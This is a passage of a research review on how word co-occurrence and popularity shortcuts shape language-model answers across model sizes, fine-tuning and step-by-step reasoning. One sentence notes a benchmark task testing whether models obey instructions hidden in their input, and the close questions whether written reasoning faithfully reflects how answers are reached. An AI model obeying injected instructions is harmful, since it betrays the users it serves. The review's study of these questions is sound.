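In these experiments, the models mostly followed a link because they had no better information about the person or place. Research on knowledge overshadowing looks at cases where the training text contains the right answer but a more common fact competes with it. A different research team, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, introduced the term. When they asked a 7-billion-parameter OLMo for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The model had followed one condition in the question and ignored the other. In general, condition A overshadows condition B when

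P(answer | A, B) ≈ P(answer | A)

To test the cause, the researchers fine-tuned models on invented facts in which one condition was 10 to 100 times as common as another. They then calculated a relative rate, which is how often a model gave the common condition's answer to questions about the rare condition, divided by how often it gave that answer to questions about the common one. If a model recalls the common fact 90% of the time and wrongly gives the same answer to 45% of the rare questions, the relative rate is 0.5. Because the rate counts only the common condition's answer, it is closer to a measure of co-occurrence bias than of frequency dependence.

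The rate rose with the imbalance for every model and task. On questions about when events happened, increasing the ratio from 10:1 to 100:1 raised the rate from 45.7% to 70.5% for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and from 16.5% to 26.3% for Pythia with 410 million. The 2024 overshadowing study concludes that larger models do worse, which would be inverse scaling.

The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence on imbalance, because Llama and Pythia differ in more than size. Within the Pythia family, on random token sequences, the average rate across the four ratios barely moved:

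| Pythia parameters | Average rate (%) | Rate at 100 to 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 77.3 | 95.8 |
| 410 million | 78.7 | 92.4 |
| 1 billion | 78.4 | 99.5 |
| 1.4 billion | 78.4 | 88.2 |
| 2.8 billion | 82.1 | 92.7 |

At the highest ratio there is no clear trend at all.

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* turned the pattern into three formulas, fitted to models of up to 13 billion parameters trained from scratch on artificial sequences:

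R(P) = α log(P/P₀)

R(L) = β log(L/L₀)

R(S) = γ log(S/S₀)

R is the relative rate, and the Greek letters and the values with a zero are fitted constants. P is how many times as common the popular fact is, and S is the number of parameters. L is the total length of the shared text and the distinguishing words, divided by the length of the distinguishing words. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer", one of the seven words, distinguishes a singer from other famous North Koreans, so L is 7. According to the formula, a longer shared text makes it easier for the model to ignore "singer" and answer Kim Jong Un.

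The formulas predicted the rates of models fine-tuned on a range of natural-language tasks with an average relative error of 8.0%, so a true rate of 50% might give a prediction of 46% or 54%. The formulas can hold only over a limited range, because a logarithm keeps growing while the rate levels off. In the 2024 experiments, two models reached 100% at the highest ratio. The tasks also use invented facts with known ratios, and according to the same study, nobody can yet measure the popularity of real-world knowledge precisely. The study's formula for size is therefore a poor basis for predicting how current chatbots behave.

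The study also proposes a way to recover the hidden fact without retraining. It removes the overshadowed word from the question to get a shortened prompt X′, then scores each plausible answer y by

log P(y | X) − log P(y | X′)

The score gives no credit to an answer that is just as likely without the word "singer". Like PMI, it measures how much a word raises the probability of an answer. On a test of overshadowed facts, using this score raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 21.6% to 49.5%. So the knowledge was often present in the model, although the method still missed about half of the answers.

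### Learning that moves beyond the counts

Most of these experiments measure a model only after training ends. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the influence of co-occurrence throughout training. They studied symbol grounding, the way words become connected to things in the world.

They trained small models from scratch on transcripts of speech to children, which include notes on what is happening around the speakers. Each word had two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. The model therefore had to learn from the text that "book" in the scene and "book" in speech go together. For 100 common nouns, the researchers compared how surprising the spoken word was after a scene containing the matching object and after a scene containing a different one:

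gain = average of [log P(spoken word | matching scene) − log P(spoken word | other scene)]

A positive gain means the model uses the scene to predict the word. At each stage of training, Wu and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in gain between words is explained by the logarithm of the two tokens' co-occurrence count (R²).

In Transformers, the design behind most current language models, R² rose sharply early in training and then fell, while the gain kept increasing. The same happened in Mamba-2, a newer design. In an LSTM, an older design that compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size state, R² kept rising but the gain stayed small. The researchers conclude that Transformers begin with co-occurrence and later learn something that co-occurrence doesn't fully explain. They found a similar rise and fall when they replaced the written scenes with photographs.

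Another possible explanation for the fall in R² is that common words approach their maximum gain early and rarer words catch up later. The count would then explain less of the difference between words even though the models still learn from co-occurrence. Similarly, in the formula that Smith and colleagues fitted to scholarly references, the effect of frequency shrinks as quality approaches its maximum.

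Tests of the model's attention heads suggest that it learned more than a table of pairs. In a 12-layer Transformer, Wu and colleagues found an average of about seven heads, mostly in the middle layers, that carry information from the object in the scene to the point where the model predicts the spoken word. Late in training, turning these heads off raised the average surprisal of the correct word from 4.77 to 5.62, while turning off the same number of random heads left it at 4.76. The model was therefore using the object in the current scene to predict the word, which a fixed preference for common words can't do.

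The task is easier in one respect than the tests of factual knowledge. The scene token and the spoken token refer to the same thing, so their co-occurrence points to the right answer. The experiment has no wrong answer like Toronto, with a higher co-occurrence count than the right one, so it can't show whether further training would overcome a misleading pairing.

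## Comparisons of smaller and larger models

A shortcut can seem either to fade or to become more dominant as models get larger, depending on whether a study reports the number of errors it causes or their share of all errors. Suppose a small model makes 60 errors on 100 questions, 36 of them caused by a shortcut, and a larger model makes 20 errors, 16 of them caused by the same shortcut. The number of shortcut errors falls by more than half, but their share of all errors rises from 60% to 80% because the other errors fall even faster, from 24 to 4.

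Studies of model size measure shortcuts in different ways. Some count shortcut errors, which helps readers judge how often a model will mislead them. Others report the share of errors that come from shortcuts, which helps developers decide what to fix next. Others measure how much the cue changes a model's answers, which a tester can do by comparing accuracy when the cue favours the right answer with accuracy when it favours a wrong one. Some studies use measures that track none of these quantities well.

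### Typical colours of objects

Writers seldom mention what readers already know, a tendency researchers call reporting bias, so text is a poor guide to the colours of things. In Google's collection of digitised books, for example, "green banana" is much more common than "yellow banana". Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested whether larger models overcome this bias.

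They used CoDa, a dataset of 521 objects for which people had judged how typical each of 11 colours is. They gave each model a prompt such as "It is known that most bananas have the color" and compared the probabilities it assigned to the 11 colours. The main score is the percentage of objects for which the model's most probable colour is the one people judged most typical. A baseline that ranks the colours by how often each comes just before the object's name in Google Books scores 36.3%.

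In earlier work, three smaller models scored close to the baseline or below it: RoBERTa-large scored 37.6%, GPT-2 XL 36.1% and ALBERT 31.8%. Using the best of ten prompts for each object raised these scores. The table shows how GPT-3 and Google's PaLM did with a single prompt. The two correlations come from tests with five worked examples. The GPT-3 sizes are estimates, because OpenAI had not published them.

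| Model | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy, no examples (%) | Accuracy, five examples (%) | Correlation with people | Correlation with word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.35 | 17.9 | 20.5 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 | 27.6 | 28.8 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 33.6 | 42.4 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 55.5 | 63.1 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| PaLM | 8 | 29.6 | 43.8 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| PaLM | 62 | 34.2 | 58.2 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
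| PaLM | 540 | 42.6 | 64.9 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The improvement is largest for the 198 objects with one typical colour, such as carrots. Predictions from word counts are correct for 43.9% of these objects, compared with 82.3% for the largest GPT-3 and 80.8% for the largest PaLM. The researchers examined ten of PaLM's errors on such objects and found only one clear mistake, which was calling picnic baskets red. Most of the others came from ambiguous questions or from how the dataset was built.

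Liu and colleagues conclude that very large models start to overcome reporting bias. The accuracy figures support this, but the correlations between the models' answers and word counts are less clear. As PaLM gets larger, its correlation falls only from 0.62 to 0.60 with five examples, and rises from 0.62 to 0.66 without examples. GPT-3's correlation without examples rises from 0.49 to 0.65. People's judgments have a correlation of 0.44 with the counts, so a model that reproduced those judgments exactly would also have a correlation of 0.44. The largest models match people better than small models do, but their answers still correlate much more strongly with word counts than people's answers do.

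Larger models also score higher partly because they make better use of examples. A single worked example raised the largest PaLM's score from 42.6% to 63.9%. One example can't teach a model the colours of hundreds of other objects, so it probably helped by making the task clear.

The researchers limit their conclusion to local co-occurrences because their baseline counts only colour words that come just before the object's name. A longer passage can describe an object's usual colour without putting the colour word next to the object's name, and a larger model may remember more of these passages. It may also have learned that a statement about "most bananas" should give their usual colour, while writers use "green banana" for a particular banana. In both cases the model would still rely on patterns in text, but ones the baseline doesn't count. The counts also come from Google's books, so they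 may differ from those in the models' training text.

### Popular wrong answers

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* reaches the opposite conclusion about a different shortcut, the preference for famous names. The researchers had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers to each of 12,210 questions from four existing sets. They measured each answer's popularity by its Wikipedia page views, then built several versions of every question that differ only in the wrong options. All three wrong options are more popular than the right answer in the version they call the popular trap, and less popular in the reverse control.

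The researchers report accuracy, how often a model picks one of the two most popular options, and the correlation between correctness and the popularity of the chosen option. They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, on the popular trap. Average accuracy rose from 37.4% to 57.8%, but the correlation stayed between −0.82 and −0.89. They conclude that larger models are more accurate but hardly less biased.

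The correlation is weak evidence for this, because the design of the trap makes it strongly negative whatever a model does. A right answer is always the least popular option, and a wrong answer is always a more popular one. Suppose that every right answer a model gives is also less popular than every wrong answer it gives to other questions, and that no two popularity scores are equal. The correlation then depends only on the model's accuracy p:

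ρ = −√(3p(1 − p))

Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time and give a correlation of −0.75. A model that was right half the time would have a correlation of −0.87. For the accuracies of the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, the formula gives −0.84 and −0.86, close to the study's results. A correlation in this range would therefore appear even if popularity had no effect on a model's answers.

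The table shows more detailed results, which are easier to compare with the invented example. They come from the trap version of MuSiQue, a set of questions that each combine several facts. Every popular choice in this version is an error, so the last column gives popular choices as a share of all errors.

| Qwen2.5 parameters (billions) | All errors (%) | Popular wrong choices (%) | Share of errors (%) |
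|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65.9 | 61.6 | 93 |
| 1.5 | 63.7 | 60.3 | 95 |
| 3 | 58.7 | 55.3 | 94 |
| 7 | 58.0 | 55.0 | 95 |
| 32 | 52.6 | 49.1 | 93 |

The number of popular wrong choices falls by about a fifth from the smallest model to the largest, while their share of the errors stays the same. That high share may not reflect a preference for famous names. Falcon-7B got 26.1% of these questions right, about what guessing would achieve, yet 96% of its errors count as popular choices. Taken literally, it picked the third most popular option about 3% of the time and the least popular one 26% of the time. A preference for famous names would not produce that pattern, so the figures may partly reflect how the study scored popularity.

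A better test compares a model's accuracy when the wrong options are famous (the popular trap) with its accuracy when the right one is (the reverse control). Averaged over 22 open models and the four question sets, accuracy was 43.8% in the trap and 43.3% in the control. A strong preference for famous names should have made the trap much harder. The researchers suggest that very famous options are sometimes easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. That could hide a preference for fame, but it also means that the trap changes the options' relevance as well as their popularity.

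Stronger evidence comes from questions that a model had already answered correctly without seeing any options. Five models together got only 52% of these right in the popular trap, so the options must have drawn them away from answers they could produce. The study gives no matching figure for the reverse control, so less famous options might have had the same effect.

The researchers also tested three leading commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and two reasoning models (o1-mini and QwQ-32B), all released in 2024 or 2025. Their correlations in the trap were weaker, from −0.41 to −0.65, and o1-mini's was the weakest. Accuracy also dropped when popular wrong options replaced randomly chosen ones, from 70.1% to 64.5% for o1-mini, from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude and from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini. These drops are better evidence of a popularity effect than the correlations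 are.

However, some of the figures for these models conflict. Claude answered 58.7% of the trap questions correctly and supposedly chose one of the two most popular options on 50.5%. The right answer is never one of those two options, so the percentages should not total more than 100%. The results for commercial and reasoning models are therefore best treated as tentative.

### When the cue and the knowledge are both present

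Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, measured models' knowledge separately from their use of cues. They asked ten models, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" and also asked for the length of each river. If a model gives lengths that put the rivers in the right order but picks the shorter river, the error can't be due to missing knowledge.

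The models' figures were generally much more accurate than their choices. Larger models chose better but didn't always give more accurate figures. Mistral-7B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave more accurate figures than some much larger models, even though they chose less well.

The researchers examined three cues: which name came first in the question, which was more popular on Wikipedia, and which had a word vector closer to words like "longest" than to words like "shortest". The vectors stand in for co-occurrence. These cues often agree with the truth, since Mount Everest is famous because it is tall. The researchers therefore selected questions so that each cue favoured the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the other cues. They measured the effect of a cue with a risk ratio:

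RR = P(correct | cue favours the right answer) / P(correct | cue favours the wrong answer)

A ratio of 1 means that the cue makes no difference. The ratio was about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and about 1.05 to 1.15 for co-occurrence, and both effects were present at every model size. Name order mattered most, with a ratio of almost 2 for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. For the models' own figures, the same ratio compares questions on which those figures gave the right order with questions on which they did not. This ratio grew with model size, to about 1.5 in the largest models.

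Lehmann and colleagues warn against comparing these ratios between models. Suppose a helpful cue raises a small model's accuracy from 50% to 60% and a larger model's from 80% to 90%. The cue seems to matter less to the larger model if we compare risk ratios (1.13 versus 1.20), equally to both if we compare gains in accuracy (ten points each), and more to the larger model if we compare the share of errors removed (half versus a fifth).

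A second analysis avoids part of this problem by trying to predict each choice. For the smallest models, a simple formula based on the three cues predicted choices better than the models' own figures did. For larger models, the figures predicted choices better, although the cues remained competitive. The largest models also relied more on their figures when the figures were accurate, which the smallest did not. Larger models therefore seem to make better use of their knowledge, although popularity and co-occurrence still have a small effect on their choices.

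### Three sizes with the same fine-tuning data

Shortcuts can also enter during fine-tuning, after a model has learned most of its facts. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3 in *Chunky Post-Training*. Tülu 3 is a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1. The institute published the fine-tuning data, so the researchers could look for accidental patterns in it. For example, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, and 85% of those uses come from a single set of programming exercises. Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions with unrequested code.

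Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. To compare them, the researchers chose three cues. Questions in Malay or Indonesian led to very short replies, and the phrase "Write a Python function" led to code without an introduction. A character's backstory in a mathematics problem led to a particular layout of the solution. For each cue, they added it to a set of prompts and measured how much more often the model showed the behaviour:

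effect = rate with the cue − rate without the cue

All three sizes had learned the patterns. The smallest followed them most consistently, but the researchers saw no obvious trend and concluded that scale makes little difference. They plot the results but give no numbers in the text. This is a cleaner comparison of sizes than most because the models share their fine-tuning data and belong to the same generation. However, it concerns the style of replies, and a model can pick up a stylistic habit without getting any fact wrong.

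Murray and colleagues found another pattern that does affect factual answers. The fine-tuning data contains about 250 questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, paired with answers that reject the premise. After this training, Tülu 3 also answered that Benjamin Franklin had not invented the lightning rod. Such errors became less common when the researchers retrained the model with fewer of these examples, or with added questions about real inventions, so the training data caused them. The experiments used the 8-billion-parameter model, so it is unknown whether a larger one would make the same mistake less often.

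Commercial models make similar errors. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, and the researchers couldn't search the model's training data for the cause of the error.

### How size makes up for rarity

The formula that Smith and colleagues fitted to scholarly references gives a quantitative account of how size and frequency work together. Its quality score measures whether the ten references that a model lists on a topic are real and relevant. With the fitted constants, the formula is

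quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is again the number of scholarly works on the topic. The formula explains 60% of the variance (R² = 0.599). Size alone accounts for 42 percentage points of this, and frequency adds 18.

The table gives the quality that the formula predicts for models of three sizes on two topics, one with 100,000 works and one with 1,000. The shortfall is the distance from a perfect score of 1.

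| Parameters (billions) | Common topic | Rare topic | Difference | Rare topic's share of the total shortfall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 53 |
| 70 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 58 |
| 405 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 64 |

The largest model does much better than the smallest on both topics, but the difference between the two topics is twice as large. As models grow, the rare topic also accounts for a larger share of the remaining errors, as shortcut errors did in the invented example. The same formula applies at every size, so neither result requires a change in how the models work.

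According to the same formula, a model needs k^(0.46/1.48), or about k^0.31, times as many parameters to maintain the same quality on a topic with k times fewer works. It must be about twice as large for a topic that is 10 times rarer, and about 4.2 times as large for one that is 100 times rarer. The 70-billion-parameter model scores 0.46 on the common topic, and a model would need about 290 billion parameters to match that score on the rare one.

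These multiples become impractical for very rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic. The rounded constants printed in the paper give about 33 trillion. Both estimates are far outside the 1 billion to 405 billion parameters used for the fit, so they are more useful as illustrations of the problem's scale than as predictions about future models.

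The references that larger models got right were less famous. The median paper correctly recalled by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Some smaller models repeated names or titles. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters used the surname Smith in all 24 topics. Larger models more often named a real paper but got some of its details wrong. The smallest models' repetition of common names resembles a shortcut, but the study didn't compare each wrong answer's frequency with the right one's.

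The number of works on a topic is also an imperfect measure of how often each fact appears in a model's training data. A topic with more works has more correct answers, so listing ten real references is easier for climate change than for a topic with only 32 papers. Some of the apparent effect of frequency may come from this difference in the number of correct answers.

### Inverse scaling and its reversals

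A few tests have suggested that larger models do worse. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. The 2021 TruthfulQA paper reported that larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, and suggested that they had learned the misconceptions better. The result became a well-known example of inverse scaling.

A contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize then invited researchers to submit other tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports eleven such tasks, identified using models of up to 280 billion parameters. In one, Memo Trap, a model has to finish a well-known phrase with an unusual word but can easily give the familiar ending instead. Another, NeQA, consists of multiple-choice questions with a negation added.

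Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, repeated the tests with PaLM models of up to 540 billion parameters, trained with five times as much computation as the models tested earlier. Only four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling. On several others, performance first fell with size and then rose. They suggest that these tasks contain an easier, distracting task. In their explanation, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distracting one, and only the largest can ignore it and do the real one.

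Performance did not always recover fully when the trend reversed. *Inverse Scaling* reports that the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on Memo Trap and NeQA. The opposite reversal occurred on a task that tests whether a model obeys instructions hidden in its input, where performance first improved with size and then got worse. A trend measured over a limited range of model sizes is therefore a poor guide to performance beyond that range.

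Memo Trap is the task closest to co-occurrence, because a learned sequence of words competes with what the prompt requires. Zhang and colleagues compared Memo Trap to the less certain trend with model size in their own 2024 study of overshadowing.

Average scores can look flat as models grow even while scores on easy and hard questions are changing. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted MMLU questions by difficulty and compared Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text. On six hard questions, scores fell between the 70-million-parameter model and the 160-million-parameter one, then rose again at 1 billion parameters. Six easy questions showed the opposite pattern. These twelve questions were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common such patterns are.

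Smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. Models with at least 70 billion parameters did better than those with 10 billion or fewer on 715 problems, but the smaller models did better on 115 (7.7%), by an average of 28 points.

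Hakim suspected that the large models were introducing errors by writing too much. To test this, he gave seven models the 115 problems again and asked for brief answers. With the ordinary prompt, the small models were right 84.4% of the time and the large ones 40.2%. Asking for brevity raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 points and lowered the small models' by 3.1, which reduced the gap from 44.2 points to 14.8. The large models moved ahead on the mathematics and science problems, though there were only 13 and 11 of these. On BoolQ, a test of reading comprehension, the gap stayed at about 24 points, perhaps because the models needed the extra words to combine information from different sentences.

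The effect is probably inflated because Hakim chose problems on which large models had done badly. With so many problems, some of these results must have been bad luck, so almost any new prompt would have raised the large models' scores. Giving the same instruction for all 1,485 problems would show how much of the improvement comes from brevity. Still, the small models' scores hardly fell, although the selection favoured them too, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Before attributing a reversal to stronger shortcuts, researchers should check whether it persists when the length of the answers changes.

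### Data, tuning and model generation

When developers make a larger model, they usually change other things as well. *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024) separates size from the amount of data by training models on facts from a database. With the data fixed, larger models that trained for longer made fewer false statements. The rate of false statements went up with more data, which meant more separate facts to memorise, and a model needed at least 20 passes over the data to get close to its lowest error rate. Comparing a small model with a larger one trained on more text therefore combines two effects that worked in opposite directions in this experiment.

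A model's generation can matter more than its size. In the popular-trap version of MuSiQue, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters was right 29.9% of the time, and Llama 3 with 8 billion was right 45.5% of the time. This 15.6-point gain is larger than the 13.3 points Qwen2.5 gained from a 64-fold increase in size. Smith and colleagues found differences in quality of up to 0.23 between models of the same size, while their formula predicts a gain of 0.29 on the common topic when a model grows from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. Anyone comparing an old small model with a new large one would mistake improvements from better data or training methods for effects of size.

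The effect of instruction tuning depends on how a test collects its answers. Zephyr-7B, a tuned version of Mistral-7B, did slightly worse than Mistral-7B in the same popular trap (40.6% against 43.0%). In that study, the testers compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, so a model didn't need to follow instructions. In KoLA, models had to write out their answers, and those without instruction tuning almost always failed.

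These differences also affect the size comparisons in earlier studies. Peng and colleagues changed the fine-tuning method for their largest T5 models, and Kang and Choi compared open models with ChatGPT versions that also differed in training text and tuning. The comparisons in EWoK isolate size better because each covers two base models from one family, and the larger model did only slightly better.

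Experiments that vary only model size tend to cover a narrow range. The surname experiments of Wang and colleagues, for example, stopped at 1 billion parameters. The PaLM family covers a much wider range, from 8 billion to 540 billion. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing models within a family because its members generally share their training text. Within both PaLM and GPT-3, the colour results still show accuracy rising with size.

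## Whether step-by-step reasoning removes the shortcuts

A model can also do better without getting larger if it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train reasoning models to do this, and a tester can get a similar effect from many ordinary models by asking for the steps in the prompt. A larger model has more parameters in which to store facts, while written steps give a model more chances to use what its existing parameters contain.

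Let r stand for a series of steps that a model might write for a question q. The probability that the model ends with answer a is

P(a | q) = Σ P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

where the sum runs over all possible r. The same parameters produce both factors. A model that first associates Canada with Toronto might write that Toronto is the largest city but the government sits in Ottawa, and then answer Ottawa. Here the steps correct an association by using a fact the model had stored. If the model never learned where the government sits, writing more can't supply that fact. At best, the model can infer it from related facts or rule out some alternatives. The association can also influence the steps themselves, so that the model writes a convincing case for Toronto.

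*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that models often store facts they fail to produce directly, so reasoning could still improve recall a good deal.

### Recalling both accounts of a disputed fact

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests models' recall without outside sources, using ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree. For example, some give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The researchers found the disagreements in web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training text. They kept a question only if independent sources supported both answers and human reviewers approved it.

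The models had no search tool or documents. They were prompted to give every value they remembered from reputable sources. Recall counts as complete if a reply contains both accounts, partial if it contains only one, and failed if it contains neither or adds a wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the replies and agreed with human graders on 90% to 93% of them. The table shows results for 7 of the 32 models, in per cent, with reasoning turned on.

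| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 1.7 | 17.0 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 12.3 | 46.3 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 21.0 | 55.9 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 28.2 | 57.2 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 32.3 | 59.2 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0 | 52.2 | 2.8 |
| Kimi K3 (best score) | 52.4 | 45.3 | 2.4 |

Larger Qwen models recalled much more, but their failures were more often partial. Among replies that did not recall both accounts, the share that recalled one rose from 17% for the smallest model to 87% for the largest.

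Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's complete recall by 14.0 points, from about 31% to 45%, and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12.9 points. The models received no new information, so they must already have stored many of the accounts they had left out. Some of the gain may also come from more carefully following the instruction to list every value.

Gains this large were unusual. Across 22 comparisons of the same model with more and less reasoning, the average gain was 4.1 points for disagreements involving changes over time or the boundaries of an event. For the other three kinds of disagreement, it was between 1.3 and 1.9 points and not statistically significant. In the Qwen3.5 family, reasoning added 0.7 to 4.4 points for models with at least 9 billion parameters and lowered the scores of the two smallest models by 0.6 and 0.4 points. Pan and colleagues suggest that reasoning can suppress the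 less common account in small models, but those losses amount to about seven and four questions out of 1,094, too few to establish a pattern.

One of their examples shows how such a loss can happen. Without reasoning, the 2-billion-parameter model gave Frederick Douglass's birth year as 1818 and mentioned that some sources give 1817. With reasoning, it gave 1818 and referred only to "occasional variations". The second reply earns less credit, though it is a reasonable answer.

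The scoring therefore measures completeness, which is not quite the same as recall or accuracy. A model might be able to recall the rarer account but omit it because the source appears unreliable or out of date. Early reports, for instance, said that 78 members of New Zealand's parliament had voted for the first reading of a marriage bill, and later reports corrected the count to 80. No model gave both numbers, but omitting the superseded count is not clearly a failure of recall.

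### Which account a model remembers

Pan and colleagues also counted the documents that support each account in a large web collection, and fitted the formula

Y = α + β₁ × z(common) + β₂ × z(rare) + error

Here Y is the share of models with a given outcome on a question, and each z is the logarithm of an account's document count, rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation. With the rarer account's count held fixed, a one-unit increase for the common account was associated with a failed-recall share 10.2 percentage points lower and a partial-recall share 14.2 points higher. A one-unit increase for the rarer account was associated with a complete-recall share 15.1 points higher and almost no change in the failed-recall share.

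Most of this looks like frequency dependence applied to each account separately, but there is weak evidence that the accounts also compete. When the number of documents for the rarer account was held constant, complete recall was 4.0 points lower with more documents for the common one. Knowledge overshadowing predicts an association in this direction, but this one is much smaller than the association with the rarer account's own document count.

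The web collection is a stand-in for the models' training text. The outcomes also record how many accounts a model gave, not which ones, so the preference for the common account is partly an inference, though individual questions support it. When asked the price of the Freedom 251, 24 of the 32 models gave one of the two reported prices, almost always the better-known $4 rather than $7. The regression pools the models, so it can't show whether reasoning weakens the link between recall and document counts, as it would have to do to remove the shortcut.

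### More answers, right and wrong

Reasoning can also make a model answer when it would otherwise have said it was unsure. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) sorts replies from three models into correct, incorrect and uncertain. The table gives percentages without reasoning, then with it.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
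| Qwen | 53.3 / 61.3 | 20.6 / 29.3 | 26.2 / 9.5 |
| DeepSeek | 51.5 / 56.7 | 21.0 / 19.9 | 27.5 / 23.3 |
| Doubao | 44.3 / 62.8 | 12.5 / 21.1 | 43.2 / 16.1 |

Qwen, Doubao and DeepSeek all gave more correct answers with reasoning, but Qwen's wrong answers rose by 8.7 points, slightly more than its correct ones. Among questions answered definitely, accuracy fell from 72% to 68% for Qwen and from 78% to 75% for Doubao, but rose from 71% to 74% for DeepSeek. These figures are evidence about recall only if the models answered without searching the web. They are consistent with the idea that writing out steps sometimes helps a model recall a fact and sometimes just leads it to a confident guess.

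### Reasoning about options without the question

If reasoning replaced shortcuts with knowledge, it should help more when a model sees the whole question than when it sees only the answer options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested this with 12 models and 1,000 questions from each of the benchmarks ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. Each model answered with the full question and with only the options, both with and without reasoning. Models that had no built-in reasoning mode were prompted to write out their steps.

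Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw the full questions, and in 15 when they saw only the options. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC without seeing the questions, so reasoning models can still get a lot from the options. Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to high made the model's reasoning steps longer but improved its options-only accuracy only slightly.

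The effect of reasoning is clearest on SuperGPQA, the hardest of the three tests. Without reasoning, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about as well from the options alone as from the full questions, so clues in the options could have accounted for most of their scores. Reasoning noticeably widened the gap between the two scores, so the models evidently made more use of the question when they wrote out steps, though they may still have used clues in the options.

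One of the researchers read 180 reasoning traces from three models on ARC to find out how models choose an answer when they see the options but not the question. The models recalled facts about the options, eliminated false ones, looked for patterns, guessed the missing question or relied on superficial cues. One model picked 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. The models were wrong more often when they relied on superficial cues than when they used the other strategies.

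When a model guessed the question and then chose the right option, its guess meant the same as the real question in 83% of cases on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose the wrong option, the figures were 9% and 13%. We would expect this gap if the models were answering the questions they had guessed, because they do well on these benchmarks when they see the real questions. The gap could also arise if a model chose an option first and then wrote a question to fit it.

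Whether guessing the question is a shortcut depends on what the test is meant to measure. If three options are non-renewable resources and the fourth is renewable, the question may only be testing whether the model can tell them apart. None of the guessed questions matched an original word for word, but a model could still have memorised a question and paraphrased it.

### Written steps as a record

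These conclusions assume that the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues checked this in three ways. The models usually gave the same answer with and without reasoning. GPT-5 could predict a model's answer from that model's steps more than 90% of the time. When the researchers planted an obvious cue, such as a duplicated option, the models mentioned it in their steps.

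The first two checks would also succeed if a model chose by association and then wrote a justification. The third is more informative, but a duplicated option is easy to notice and describe, while a preference that comes from word counts may not show up in the written steps. For example, a model that favours Toronto because it often appears with "Canada" could write only that Toronto is Canada's best-known city. Balepur and colleagues treat the steps as "soft evidence", which seems right for superficial cues but may be too strong for co-occurrence.

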